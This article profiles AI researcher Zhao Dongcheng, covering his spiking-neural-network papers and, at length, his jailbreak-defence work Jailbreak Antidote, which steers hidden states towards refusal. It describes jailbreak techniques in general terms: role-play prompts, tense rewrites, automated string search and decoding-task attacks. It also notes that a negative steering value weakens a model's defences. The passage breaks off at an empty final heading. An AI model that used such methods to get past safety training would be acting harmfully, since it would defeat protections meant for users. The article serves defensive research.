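# Zhao Dongcheng: from spiking neural networks to language-model safety in Beijing

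## Education and posts, 2016 to 2026

Zhao Dongcheng (赵东城), who publishes as Dongcheng Zhao, is a Chinese AI researcher. He studied mathematics at Xidian University in Xi'an and earned his doctorate under Yi Zeng at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing. He stayed on as an assistant professor in Zeng's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab (BrainCog Lab). Most of his papers concern spiking neural networks, whose units signal in pulses, roughly as brain cells do. From 2024 he also worked on keeping language models from giving harmful answers, some of it under the name of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a municipal research body that Zeng leads. By June 2026 he listed his post as associate professor at the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology (CEBSIT), a neuroscience centre of the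 Chinese Academy of Sciences.

An ordinary artificial neural network passes continuous numbers from one layer of units to the next. In a spiking neural network, a unit accumulates its input over time and sends a single pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version also loses part of its charge at every step. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FireFly-S*, a hardware paper that Zhao co-wrote, give the rule as

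V(t) = V(t − 1) + (R·I(t) − V(t − 1)) / τ

where V is the unit's charge (its "membrane potential"), I the input, R a resistance and τ a constant that sets how fast old charge fades. Researchers often set τ to 2 and R to 1, and return the charge to 0 after a spike. The charge then moves halfway towards the input at each step. Suppose the threshold is 1. A steady input of 1.5 brings the charge to 0.75 and then to 1.125, so the unit fires at the second step, while a steady input of 0.8 never makes it fire at all. Many units are silent at any given moment, and hardware that skips the silent ones saves energy. That is much of the engineering case for these networks.

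A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"), given the text so far. It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers usually train the model further so that it refuses dangerous requests.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training. People wrote the early ones by hand, often exploiting conflicts between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. Attackers have since automated the work. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that search for strings of text that trigger a harmful answer, and others that use a second language model to write and refine the prompts.

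### From Xidian to a doctorate at CASIA

Zhao received his bachelor's degree from Xidian in 2016 and his doctorate from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2021, according to his author biography in the *FireFly-S* paper. On the BrainCog Lab website, he says that he studied in Xidian's School of Mathematics and Statistics and that Zeng supervised his doctorate, but he names CASIA, not the university, as the institution where he earned it.

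The conflict is smaller than it looks, because young researchers at CASIA commonly belong to both institutions. *FireFly-S* lists two addresses for each of its student authors, one at a school of the university and one at the BrainCog Lab in CASIA.

Zhao very probably arrived at CASIA in 2016, though no source states the date. His e-mail address at the institute contains that year, and three of his co-authors on *FireFly-S* have addresses of the same form, containing the years in which they finished their bachelor's degrees (2021, 2022 and 2023). Zhao's first paper also dates from 2016. It appears in *Publications*, his own list of his work, as a conference paper on a spiking network with a memory inspired by the hippocampus, the brain structure most closely tied to forming memories. Tielin Zhang was the first author and Zeng the second.

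The doctorate seems to have taken about five years. Zhao lists six papers from 2016 to 2020 and is first author on two: a 2019 paper on visual tracking (following an object through a video) and a 2020 paper on training spiking networks.

### Assistant professor, and two awards

Zhao took a faculty post within about a year of his doctorate. The Chinese Academy of Sciences called him an assistant professor in a June 2022 news item about a training algorithm from Zeng's team. Zhao said in the item that, in theory, the algorithm achieves competitive accuracy with only about 3% of the energy used by a conventional network of the same structure.

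Two years later, Zhao's stated interests had hardly changed. His biography in the *FireFly-S* manuscript, which dates from the end of August 2024, lists learning algorithms for spiking networks, the interaction of thalamus and cortex, and visual object tracking. It does not mention language models, although a preprint on jailbreak attacks that he co-authored came out that October. The biography was either already out of date or written just before the change in his work became visible.

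By 2025 the lab's website now listed him as an assistant professor at both the BrainCog Lab and the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, which Zeng also directed. ("Superalignment" is the problem of keeping AI systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. Some papers give the laboratory's English name as "Safe AI and Superalignment".) He listed a platform for testing language models against jailbreaks first among his projects, ahead of two pieces of software for spiking networks.

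Zhao also lists the Cell Press China Paper of the Year Award in interdisciplinary science for both 2022 and 2023. He received the second in November 2024. The award goes to papers, so he shares the credit with his co-authors. He does not name the winning papers, but *Publications* leaves only one candidate for each year, both in the Cell Press journal *Patterns*. The 2022 paper is on a biologically plausible way of training spiking networks, and the 2023 paper presents BrainCog, the lab's software platform for brain-inspired AI. Both awards were therefore almost certainly for work on spiking networks, not AI safety.

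### Yi Zeng and the regular co-authors

Yi Zeng took his bachelor's degree in 2004 and his doctorate in 2010, both at Beijing University of Technology. The Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab lists him as its director and as founding director of CASIA's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He is also a principal investigator at CEBSIT and a professor in the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' schools of Future Technology and Humanities. He directs the Beijing Key Laboratory and leads Beijing-AISI as well, so he holds a position at every institution that has employed Zhao since Zhao's doctorate.

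Zhao's publication list contains 68 papers and preprints from 2016 to 2026, and Zeng is an author of every one.

Guobin Shen is the next most frequent name, with 44 of the 68. Shen finished a bachelor's degree at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou in 2021 and then became a doctoral student of Zeng's at the BrainCog Lab. Yiting Dong is an author of 22, nearly all of them since 2023, and most of those are joint papers with Shen as well. (Sicheng Shen, the first author of two of the 2026 papers discussed here, is a different person.)

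Author order is a poor guide to Zhao's share of the work on these 68 papers. His name comes first on only five, but he marks another 25 as "co-first author", a label for authors who contributed equally. Guobin Shen's name precedes his on many of those 25. Outsiders usually can't tell what each of them did on a given paper, or whose opinions it expresses.

### Changing affiliations and the move to CEBSIT

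From late 2025, Zhao's listed affiliations change from paper to paper. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025), a paper on training language models to refuse, lists him at Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Key Laboratory and Long-term AI, a centre in Beijing. It also lists the BrainCog Lab, but for Guobin Shen, Zeng and others, not Zhao.

Papers from early 2026 suggest that Zhao had not left the lab. *TEFormer* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a study of spiking networks first posted in January, lists CASIA as his only institution. The single-neuron paper on language-model safety by Shen and colleagues, from February, lists him at Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Key Laboratory and the BrainCog Lab.

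The listed affiliations most likely followed each paper's subject. The two safety papers name the safety institutions, while the spiking-network paper, *TEFormer*, does not. *TEFormer* omits Beijing-AISI even for Zeng, who runs it. A missing affiliation on one of these papers is therefore weak evidence that a researcher had left an institution.

The post at CEBSIT is a clearer break, taking Zhao from assistant to associate professor and from an institute of automation to a centre for neuroscience. He had announced it by June 2026, but the exact date of his appointment is unknown, and the papers do little to establish it. *Incorporating brain-inspired mechanisms for multimodal learning in artificial intelligence* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 June 2026, lists four institutions for its six authors, and CEBSIT is not one of them. But the team had posted a first version in May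 2025, and authors often keep the address where they did the work. Zhao seems most likely to have been appointed in the first half of 2026.

CASIA and CEBSIT are closely linked. According to the State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology (2026), which belongs to CEBSIT, the academy formed the laboratory from an older neuroscience laboratory and added groups from CASIA and the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology. China's science ministry approved it in January 2025. Its stated aims include brain-inspired AI systems based on principles of cognition, which is close to what Zhao had been working on in Beijing. Zeng's position at CEBSIT is a second link. Neither link shows that Zhao works in that laboratory or still works in a group of Zeng's.

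He has also changed how he describes his research. By mid-2026 he described it as biologically plausible and computationally efficient spiking neural networks, and he was looking for interns interested in that field. He did not mention safety in the description, although he still listed the jailbreak-testing platform among his selected projects and *Safety Instincts* among his recent successes. This looks like a return to his first subject, but a few lines written to attract students to a neuroscience centre would probably emphasise that subject anyway.

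It is unclear whether Zhao still has a role at Beijing-AISI, as no announcement that he left or statement that he stayed has come to light. In June 2026 his Google Scholar profile still listed the institute as his affiliation, although he was already presenting himself as a member of CEBSIT. The profile may be out of date, as researchers' profiles often are, or he may have a second, part-time affiliation, which would not be unusual in a circle where Zeng holds half a dozen.

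Zhao's projects in brain-inspired research are due to end later than his safety projects. On safety, he led a one-year project for a company on how alignment works in large models, which was to end in July 2026. He also took part in a project on superalignment, funded through Beijing's science and technology commission and due to end in September 2026. His two brain-inspired projects run until December 2027. He leads one, under the National Natural Science Foundation of China's scheme for young scientists, on spiking networks that combine detailed models of single neurons with several kinds of neural circuit. He is a member of the other, on continual learning, the ability to learn new tasks without losing old ones.

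## Brain-inspired research with Yi Zeng, 2018 to 2026

Much of Zhao's work with Zeng deals with how to train spiking neural networks. The standard way of training a neural network does not work on them directly, because a spike is all or nothing.

The standard way to train a neural network is backpropagation. It starts from the error at the network's output and works back through the layers, calculating how much a small change in the strength of each connection (its "weight") would alter the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The calculation only works if a slightly larger input to a unit produces a slightly different output. In a spiking unit with a threshold of 1, raising the charge from 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't change the output, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 produces a spike. The slope of the response is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is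 undefined.

One way around this is to train a conventional network and then convert it to a spiking one, using each unit's firing rate to represent a continuous number. Converted networks are slow, because a unit needs many time steps to represent a number accurately as a rate. Another way is to keep backpropagation but replace the slope of a spike with an invented one, called a "surrogate gradient". *Improving Stability and Performance of Spiking Neural Networks through Enhancing Temporal Consistency* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a triangular function for this slope, which is 2 when the charge is exactly at the threshold and shrinks to 0 once the charge is 0.5 above or below it.

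In early papers, Zhao and colleagues took a third approach and looked for learning rules that a brain might plausibly use. Zhao was third author, after Tielin Zhang and Zeng, on two such conference papers in 2018. Both trained spiking networks with "plasticity" rules, which strengthen or weaken a connection according to the activity of the cells it joins. They also used equilibrium propagation, in which the network settles into a stable state by itself, then settles again while its output is pushed towards the right answer. The difference between the two states guides the changes in the weights. In *GLSNN* (2020), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues criticised the technique, including its use in their own earlier papers, because networks with many layers have trouble settling.

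### GLSNN, 2020

*GLSNN* was their replacement. Zhao is the first of its five authors. The division of labour is on record for this paper. Zhao and Zeng designed the study and ran the experiments, and they wrote the paper with Zhang.

The method is based on two features of the brain. Many connections in the cortex run from higher areas to lower ones, and a synapse changes mainly in response to the two cells it connects. Backpropagation fits neither feature well. It passes the error back one layer at a time, and it requires the return path to have the same weights as the forward path, a symmetry that biological systems lack.

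Training begins with a forward pass, in which an image goes through several layers of leaky integrate-and-fire units for ten short time steps. Each unit passes on a value S, which is the weighted sum of its inputs plus 0.01 if the unit has just fired. Zhao and colleagues added the weighted sum because spikes alone take a long time to carry information through a deep network. But this means the layers pass continuous numbers as well as spikes, which weakens the case for using a spiking network to save energy.

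After the last time step, the program compares the output with the right answer. The error, e, is twice the difference. Each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) then receives a target, the activity it should have had:

target = S − (B·e + b)

B is a set of random feedback weights and b a set of random offsets, and both stay fixed throughout training. The error therefore goes directly from the output to each hidden layer, so no layer has to wait for the one above it. The last hidden layer is an exception, which the paper's summary of the method omits. It gets its target through the forward weights run in reverse, so the implausible symmetry remains there.

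The weights then change by a local rule. For a connection from unit j to unit i,

change ∝ S_j × (S_i − target_i)

and the program subtracts this amount, multiplied by a learning rate of 0.015, from the weight.

Suppose an output unit should give 1 but gives 0.6. The error is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. A hidden unit has an output of 0.5, a feedback weight of 0.5 and an offset of 0. Its target is 0.5 − (0.5 × −0.8) = 0.9, so it should have been more active. If the unit feeding it also has an output of 0.5, the rule gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.2. Subtracting 0.015 times that figure raises the weight between them by 0.003.

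If the random feedback weight had been −0.5, the same error would have lowered the connection's weight by 0.003. A network can learn even though chance sets the direction of these signals, because the feedback weights stay fixed while the forward weights keep changing. Over many updates, the forward weights tend to adapt until the feedback becomes useful. Lillicrap and colleagues had demonstrated this in conventional networks in 2016.

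*GLSNN* is also closer to earlier work than its vocabulary suggests. Substituting the formula for the target into the local rule gives S_j × (B·e + b), which is the sender's activity multiplied by a random mixture of the output errors. This is very similar to "direct feedback alignment", which Nøkland proposed for conventional networks in 2016. The paper also loosely calls the local rule a "differential" form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). In standard STDP, a connection strengthens when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weakens when it fires just after, but the *GLSNN* rule contains no spike times.

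### How good were the results?

With three hidden layers of 800 units each, the network reached 98.62% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. With five hidden layers of 200 units each, it reached 89.05% on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small grey pictures of clothing.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had beaten most of the spiking networks trained with backpropagation, but in their own MNIST comparison, *GLSNN* scored higher than three such networks and lower than four. The best of these scored 98.89%, only 27 more images right out of 10,000 than *GLSNN*. The network in one of the 2018 papers with Zhang, which used equilibrium propagation and several extra plasticity rules, scored 98.64%, only two more images right than *GLSNN*.

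The Fashion-MNIST result looks stronger, since a conventional network trained with backpropagation scored 88.45%, though Zhao and colleagues took that figure from another team's paper and did not rerun the comparison. They also tried several network sizes and reported the one that did best on the test images, which tends to slightly overstate a method's accuracy.

The tests in which they switched off parts of the method are more persuasive. Without any feedback connections, only the top of the network could learn. As they restored the connections one layer at a time, accuracy rose, levelled off, then jumped when the lowest layer got its feedback. The random signals evidently helped even the layers far from the output to learn.

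It is unclear whether they would do so on a difficult problem. Zenke and Ganguli (2018), in *SuperSpike*, had trained spiking networks with uniform, symmetric and random feedback and found that all three could solve the simpler tasks. A good score on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence for one kind of feedback over another. *GLSNN* used only fully connected layers, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, and left the designs normally used for photographs and video to future work.

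### Evolving circuits, 2023

Zhao's best-known paper on spiking networks shifted the focus from the learning rule to how the neurons are connected. It appeared in September 2023 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Its authors, in order, are Guobin Shen, Zhao, Yiting Dong and Zeng, with Shen and Zhao credited equally.

Most spiking networks have a layout taken from conventional deep learning, in which signals run forward from layer to layer and all the units are of one type. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-inspired neural circuit evolution for spiking neural networks*, argued that this layout limits spiking networks on complex tasks. Their method, NeuEvo, uses both excitatory units, which make others more likely to fire, and inhibitory units, which make them less likely to fire, and allows backward as well as forward connections.

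The pattern of connections among these units evolves, and four kinds of circuit can emerge. In forward excitation, activity in one group of units excites the next group, while in forward inhibition it suppresses the next group. In feedback inhibition, an active group damps the activity that drives it. In lateral inhibition, neighbouring units suppress one another, which sharpens the contrast between strong and weak responses.

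In NeuEvo, STDP shapes the circuits using only the firing of the units involved, while the weights also depend on a global error signal that reflects whether the whole network got the answer right. *GLSNN* had already paired a global signal with a local rule, but its layout was fixed, whereas local activity helps determine the layout in NeuEvo.

The tests were also much harder than recognising handwritten digits. Shen and colleagues reported the best results to date on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and on three "neuromorphic" sets (DVS-CIFAR10, DVS-Gesture and N-Caltech101). The neuromorphic recordings come from cameras that register changes in brightness as they happen instead of taking whole frames, which suits spiking networks well. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, they claimed only "advanced" performance. In reinforcement learning, where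 a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the evolved networks performed about as well as conventional ones.

In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence* (2023), Zeng, who led the team, presented the study as an idea for research on general brain-inspired intelligence. The experiments support a narrower claim, that richer wiring can help spiking networks classify images and learn from rewards. They matched conventional networks at learning from rewards, which is a respectable result because spiking networks have usually trailed conventional ones.

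### BrainCog and the return to backpropagation

Several of these papers use the same software. *BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this open-source platform for building spiking networks. Zhao is second of 19 authors and shares first authorship with Zeng, Feifei Zhao, Guobin Shen and Yiting Dong.

BrainCog provides components for both detailed neural simulation and AI tasks. Some existing programs simulate neurons in detail but cannot handle demanding AI tasks, while others train large spiking networks but draw little on neuroscience. BrainCog's neuron models range from the simple integrate-and-fire unit to a simplified version of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the flow of ions through a cell's membrane. The platform also includes several plasticity rules and backpropagation with surrogate gradients. Its components correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain.

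Zeng and colleagues used these parts to play the video game Flappy Bird, compose music, steer drones and simulate decisions in a fruit fly. In one demonstration, called the "AI Safety Risks Experiment", robots model what others perceive. So safety was already a theme in the group in 2022, although the experiment adapted a psychological test and did not involve language models.

Zhao's paper on temporal consistency also used BrainCog. It came out as a preprint in May 2023 and in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2025. Zhao was the first of five authors and shared equal credit with the second, Guobin Shen. The paper's approach to learning is very different from that of *GLSNN*, which in 2020 had criticized backpropagation because brains do not use it. By 2023, Zhao and colleagues were training with backpropagation and surrogate gradients because, they argued, plasticity rules still struggled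 with more complex structures and tasks.

They tackled a problem specific to spiking networks. Such a network gives an output at every time step, but training usually compares only the average output with the right answer. For example, a network shown a picture of a cat for two steps might strongly favour "cat" at the first and weakly favour "dog" at the second. The average is correct, so ordinary training has little to fix, but the second step is wrong, and on other pictures such errors will sometimes make the average wrong too.

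The remedy is a second penalty, for disagreement between time steps:

total loss = L_label + λ·T²·L_consistency

L_label measures how far the average output is from the right answer. L_consistency measures how far the probabilities at each step are from those at the other steps. T is a temperature that flattens the probabilities so that less likely categories also count in the comparison. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues used T = 4 and λ = 1.

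In a direct comparison on N-Caltech101, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.28% to 83.3%. On DVS-CIFAR10 it raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The benefit should be largest on recordings like these, because the input changes from one time step to the next. On ordinary photographs the method was competitive but not always best. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred categories, it scored about half a point below the leading rival. The method also made short runs more useful. On CIFAR10 the network scored 94.65% with two time steps and 95.84% with eight, so a device could skip three-quarters of the steps and lose about 1.2 points.

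### Sight and sound, and a grant to 2027

The most recent major paper came out in *Science Advances* in June 2026. Xiang He is the first of its six authors and Zhao the second, with equal credit. The paper starts from inverse effectiveness, the finding that the brain gains most from combining sight and sound when each is weak by itself, as when someone follows a conversation in a noisy room by watching the speaker's lips.

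He and colleagues turned this into a rule for training. Their network has one branch for pictures, one for sound and a "fusion" layer that joins them. During training the program checks how much probability each branch gives to the right answer, averages the two figures (U), and compares the result with the probability from the combined output (M). It then multiplies the learning rate of the fusion layer by

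ξ = γ × (1 + tanh(1 − U/M))

where γ is a constant, which worked best at 1, and tanh is a function that keeps the result within bounds. If sound alone gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, pictures alone 0.5 and the two together 0.8, then U is 0.4 and ξ is about 1.46. The fusion layer learns almost half as fast again as usual. If the separate branches do as well as the combination, ξ is 1 and nothing changes.

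The resemblance to the brain is partial. Inverse effectiveness occurs while an animal is perceiving something, but ξ only affects how fast one layer learns, so a trained network does not rely more on its fusion layer when the sound is poor. He and colleagues instead compare their rule to early development, when young animals learn from experience to combine their senses.

In the 2025 preprint, the rule improved most of the results. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of short clips of human actions, it raised accuracy with the simplest way of joining the two branches from 51.58% to 56.17% in a conventional network and from 52.85% to 55.47% in a spiking one. With a more elaborate fusion method, the spiking network rose from 54.63% to 63.53%, compared with 63.15% for the conventional network, a difference of only about ten clips. On a set of city sounds where accuracy was already near 98%, the rule made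 almost no difference and in one case slightly reduced accuracy. It also reduced the computation needed for training by 15% to 50%, because the networks needed fewer passes through the data. All the clips had matching sound and pictures, so it is still unclear how well the method works when the two are out of step or come from different places.

All of this research continued after Zhao began to work on language models in 2024. The national grant for spiking networks that Zhao leads began in January 2025. It covers neuron models, circuits and learning rules that work together, which are roughly the ingredients of *GLSNN*, BrainCog and NeuEvo. The grant probably also paid for some of the work on sight and sound, since the preprint by He and colleagues acknowledges the same fund for young scientists, although it does not name the holder of the award. In May 2025 alone, Zhao was a co-author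 of that preprint, another on hardware for spiking networks and a third on testing language models against jailbreaks.

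## The Beijing safety institute and the first language-model papers, 2024 to early 2025

Zhao's first papers on language models came out in the autumn of 2024, just as Yi Zeng took charge of a new institute, Beijing-AISI. Several bureaus of Beijing's city government set it up on 3 September, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Its deputy director, Wei Kai, also runs the AI research institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank backed by the national industry ministry.

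Beijing-AISI says it works on AI risk monitoring, evaluation, safeguards, ethics and governance. Zhao co-authored all three papers presented on its web page. One describes an attack that combines a harmful request with a laborious decoding task, making the model's safety training less likely to take effect. The other two, *StressPrompt* and *Jailbreak Antidote*, appeared at major AI conferences in 2025.

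Beijing-AISI is a municipal body, although "AISI" usually refers to a national AI safety institute such as Britain's. China's national counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the association's eight founding members and notes that Beijing-AISI is not one of them.

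This probably matters little for the institute's research, because CASIA and CAICT, where Zeng and Wei hold posts, are both members, and the network does different work. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the network mainly represents China in international discussions and shows few signs of testing models itself.

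In late 2024, Concordia AI's newsletter dated the preprint of *Jailbreak Antidote* to 3 October, a month after the institute's founding, and listed Beijing-AISI among the paper's institutions. The preprint lists the BrainCog Lab first and Beijing-AISI second, but the version that Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published at the ICLR conference lists Beijing-AISI first and the lab third. The study covers nine models and ten kinds of attack, which is a lot for four weeks, so the team probably did much of the work at the lab before the institute existed.

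### StressPrompt: do language models respond to stress?

*StressPrompt* came out in September 2024, with Guobin Shen and Zhao as joint first authors. Shen, Zhao and colleagues started from the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, which holds that people perform best under moderate stress, and asked whether the same is true of language models.

Shen and colleagues wrote 100 prompts based on four psychological theories of stress. One attributes stress at work to heavy demands combined with little control over how to meet them. Twenty people rated every prompt from 1 (minimal stress) to 10 (maximal stress), and the rounded average became the prompt's stress level. The raters agreed closely. The researchers then gave the prompts to seven language models as standing instructions and tested the models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, emotional intelligence, bias detection and other tasks.

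They concluded that the models, like people, do best under moderate stress. Their clearest case is Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 27.5% at stress level 1, 56.0% at level 5 and 53.0% at level 10.

But these figures are odd. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and a calm prompt is unlikely to remove nearly all of a model's knowledge. Even with the ordinary instruction "you are a helpful assistant", Llama-3-8B scored only 35.1%, while Phi-3-mini, a model less than half its size, scored 70.3%. Some of the prompts may simply have disrupted the format of Llama's answers. The fall at high stress is also small, at 3 points, compared with a standard deviation of nearly 8 between the scores for different prompts at level 10.

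Several other models' scores barely changed. Phi-3-mini stayed between 69.8% and 70.1% on MMLU at every stress level, and the much larger Qwen2-72B stayed between 80.8% and 81.2%. Shen and colleagues call the effect particularly pronounced on a harder, professional version of MMLU, but in their table Phi-3-mini's score on it varies by only about half a point. In mathematics, their main example is Llama-3-8B, which improved only from 0.04% to 2.93%. They also write that stress makes models worse at detecting bias, but Llama-3-70B's score on that test was 83.3% at the lowest stress level and 85.6% at the highest.

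The comparison with people is weaker still, because the 20 participants only rated the prompts and none took the tests under stress. Stressful prompts also differ from calm ones in subject, tone and what they imply about effort, and any of these differences could change a model's score.

Shen and colleagues also built what they call a "stress scanner". A language model represents its input at each layer as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. To build the scanner, Shen and colleagues collected the hidden states that the 100 prompts produced, found the direction in which these varied most, and used each prompt's position along it as a stress score. In the deeper layers, low-stress and high-stress prompts formed separate groups. They compare this to the response of the prefrontal cortex in a person under pressure. A simpler explanation is that the model represents text about stress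 differently from text about calm, just as it would for football and cookery.

No direct replication is known. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) looked for a similar curve among 16 AI agents in a simulated world, but the pressure came from what the agents had to spend to stay in the game, not from the wording of a prompt. Most of its settings were also run only once, with one model.

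### How Jailbreak Antidote works

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, the same team put the technique behind the stress scanner to a more practical use. They used it to find a direction connected with refusal, then pushed the model along that direction. Zhao is the second of the five authors, after Guobin Shen.

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first plotted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. In the deeper layers, harmless and harmful prompts formed separate groups, and jailbreak prompts fell between them. This suggests that a jailbreak works by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one inside the model. If so, moving the hidden state back towards the harmful group should restore the refusal.

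The preparation takes place once for each model. The program runs a set of harmless and harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks among them, and records the hidden state h at the last token of each prompt. It does this at several layers. For each layer it then calculates the covariance matrix

C = average of (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

where h̄ is the average hidden state. The first principal component of this matrix, d, is the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Shen and colleagues call it the "safety direction". They found that a few of its entries are much larger than the rest, so they keep only the largest, usually the top 5%, and set the others to zero with a mask, m.

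When someone then uses the model, the program changes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt:

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of d by the matching entry of m, which is 1 or 0, and α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose a hidden state has only four numbers. A harmless prompt gives (1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and a harmful one gives (1.2, 2.0, 0.3, 0.1). With two prompts, the direction of greatest variation is the line between their hidden states. The difference is (0.2, 1.8, −0.2, −0.8), and scaling it to a length of about 1 gives d = (0.1, 0.9, −0.1, −0.4). Keeping only the largest entry leaves (0, 0.9, 0, 0). If a jailbreak prompt has the hidden state (1.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), adding this with α = 1 raises only the second number, from 0.8 to 1.7. That is close to the harmful prompt's 2.0, so the model is more likely to refuse.

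A real hidden state is far longer. In Llama-3-8B it has 4,096 numbers at each layer, so 5% is about 205 of them. Preparation took under a minute for that model and about five and a half minutes for one with 72 billion parameters. After that, the method added almost no computing time, and on jailbreak attempts it saved some because refusals are short.

The formulas do not determine the sign of the principal component, so if (0.1, 0.9, −0.1, −0.4) is a solution, (−0.1, −0.9, 0.1, 0.4) is equally good. In the example, the sign came from subtracting the harmless prompt from the harmful one. With the opposite sign, the same α would push the model towards compliance. Shen and colleagues write that a positive α moves the model towards refusal, so they must have fixed the sign in a step that their equations leave out. Comparing the average harmful state with the average harmless one would be enough.

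The covariance matrix also pools all the prompts without separating harmful from harmless ones, so if they differed more in length or topic than in harmfulness, d would mostly reflect length or topic. This is probably not a serious problem in the deeper layers, where the two groups are clearly separate, but the plots show them mixed together in the early layers. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful state would be simpler and would solve both problems.

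### Results on nine models

The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100. Shen and colleagues disguised them with ten attacks. Five were role-play prompts that had circulated online, two rewrote the request in the past or future tense, and automated searches produced the other three. They compared their method with six other defences, which mostly reword the prompt, add reminders or examples to it, or run several altered copies of it.

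The table gives the defence success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that failed, averaged over the attacks. "Best rival" is the defence, among the six others, with the highest success rate on that model. The usefulness score is the percentage of harmless requests on which a judge preferred the defended model's answer to the undefended model's, so 50 means no change.

| Model | Success, no defence (%) | Success, best rival (%) | Success, Jailbreak Antidote (%) | Usefulness, best rival | Usefulness, Jailbreak Antidote |
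|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 31.8 | 52.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 36.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 29.2 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 31.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 | 81.9 | 95.5 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 88.1 | 99.4 | 31.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 86.6 | 78.0 | 26.6 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 33.9 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 | 88.2 | 100 | 35.1 | 53.5 |
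| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 | 72.3 | 93.9 | 30.4 | 52.8 |

Jailbreak Antidote blocked the most attacks on five of the nine models. A rival method blocked more on the other four but made the models much less useful. The best argument for Jailbreak Antidote is that it largely avoided this loss.

The rows for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B are identical here and almost identical in the full table, although the models come from different companies. One row is almost certainly a copying error, which leaves reliable results for eight models at most. The judge, Llama-3-70B, was also one of the models tested. It rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak, so an answer with a good deal of harmful information could still count as a successful defence.

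Shen and colleagues also tuned α separately for each model, trying 20 values. If they picked the best value by its score on the test prompts, the results are somewhat inflated. That might also explain why a defence that should at best leave harmless answers unchanged scored above 50 on eight models.

The main tests used attack prompts from earlier studies, which were not designed to beat this defence. An appendix describes a harder test, in which three automated attacks could adapt to the defended model. Jailbreak Antidote still helped. On Llama-2-7B, for example, it raised the share of one attack's attempts that were blocked from 46% to 83%. On Llama-3-8B it stopped between 91% and 95% of the adaptive attacks, compared with 99.4% of the attacks in the main test. The share that got through was therefore roughly ten times as high, though the two tests used different attacks.

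### The price of a stronger push

Raising α blocks more attacks but also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with two requests, one for a letter congratulating a colleague on an interracial marriage and one for a racist letter, disguised as a question about the past. With α at 0.28, the model wrote the congratulations and refused the racist letter, but at 0.51 it refused both. The right value also depends on the model, with a usable range of about −0.6 to 0.6 for Llama-3-8B and about −12 to 16 for Gemma-2-9B.

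It is less clear how much the 5% mask contributes. Shen and colleagues write in one place that changing 5% of the entries works almost as well as changing all of them, and in another that changing all of them sharply reduces usefulness. Both can be true, because changing every entry at the same α makes a larger overall change and does more damage, but a lower α could compensate. In that case the mask is partly another way of reducing the strength. The choice of entries does matter, since keeping the largest ones nearly always worked better than keeping a random selection.

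The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, so a company can use it on a model it runs itself, but a customer who only sends prompts to someone else's chatbot cannot. The same access makes an attack possible, because a negative α made the models easier to jailbreak than they were with no defence. Jailbreak Antidote can therefore protect an operator's model from its users, but not from someone who has downloaded the model and can change α or remove the defence.

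### Later tests by other teams

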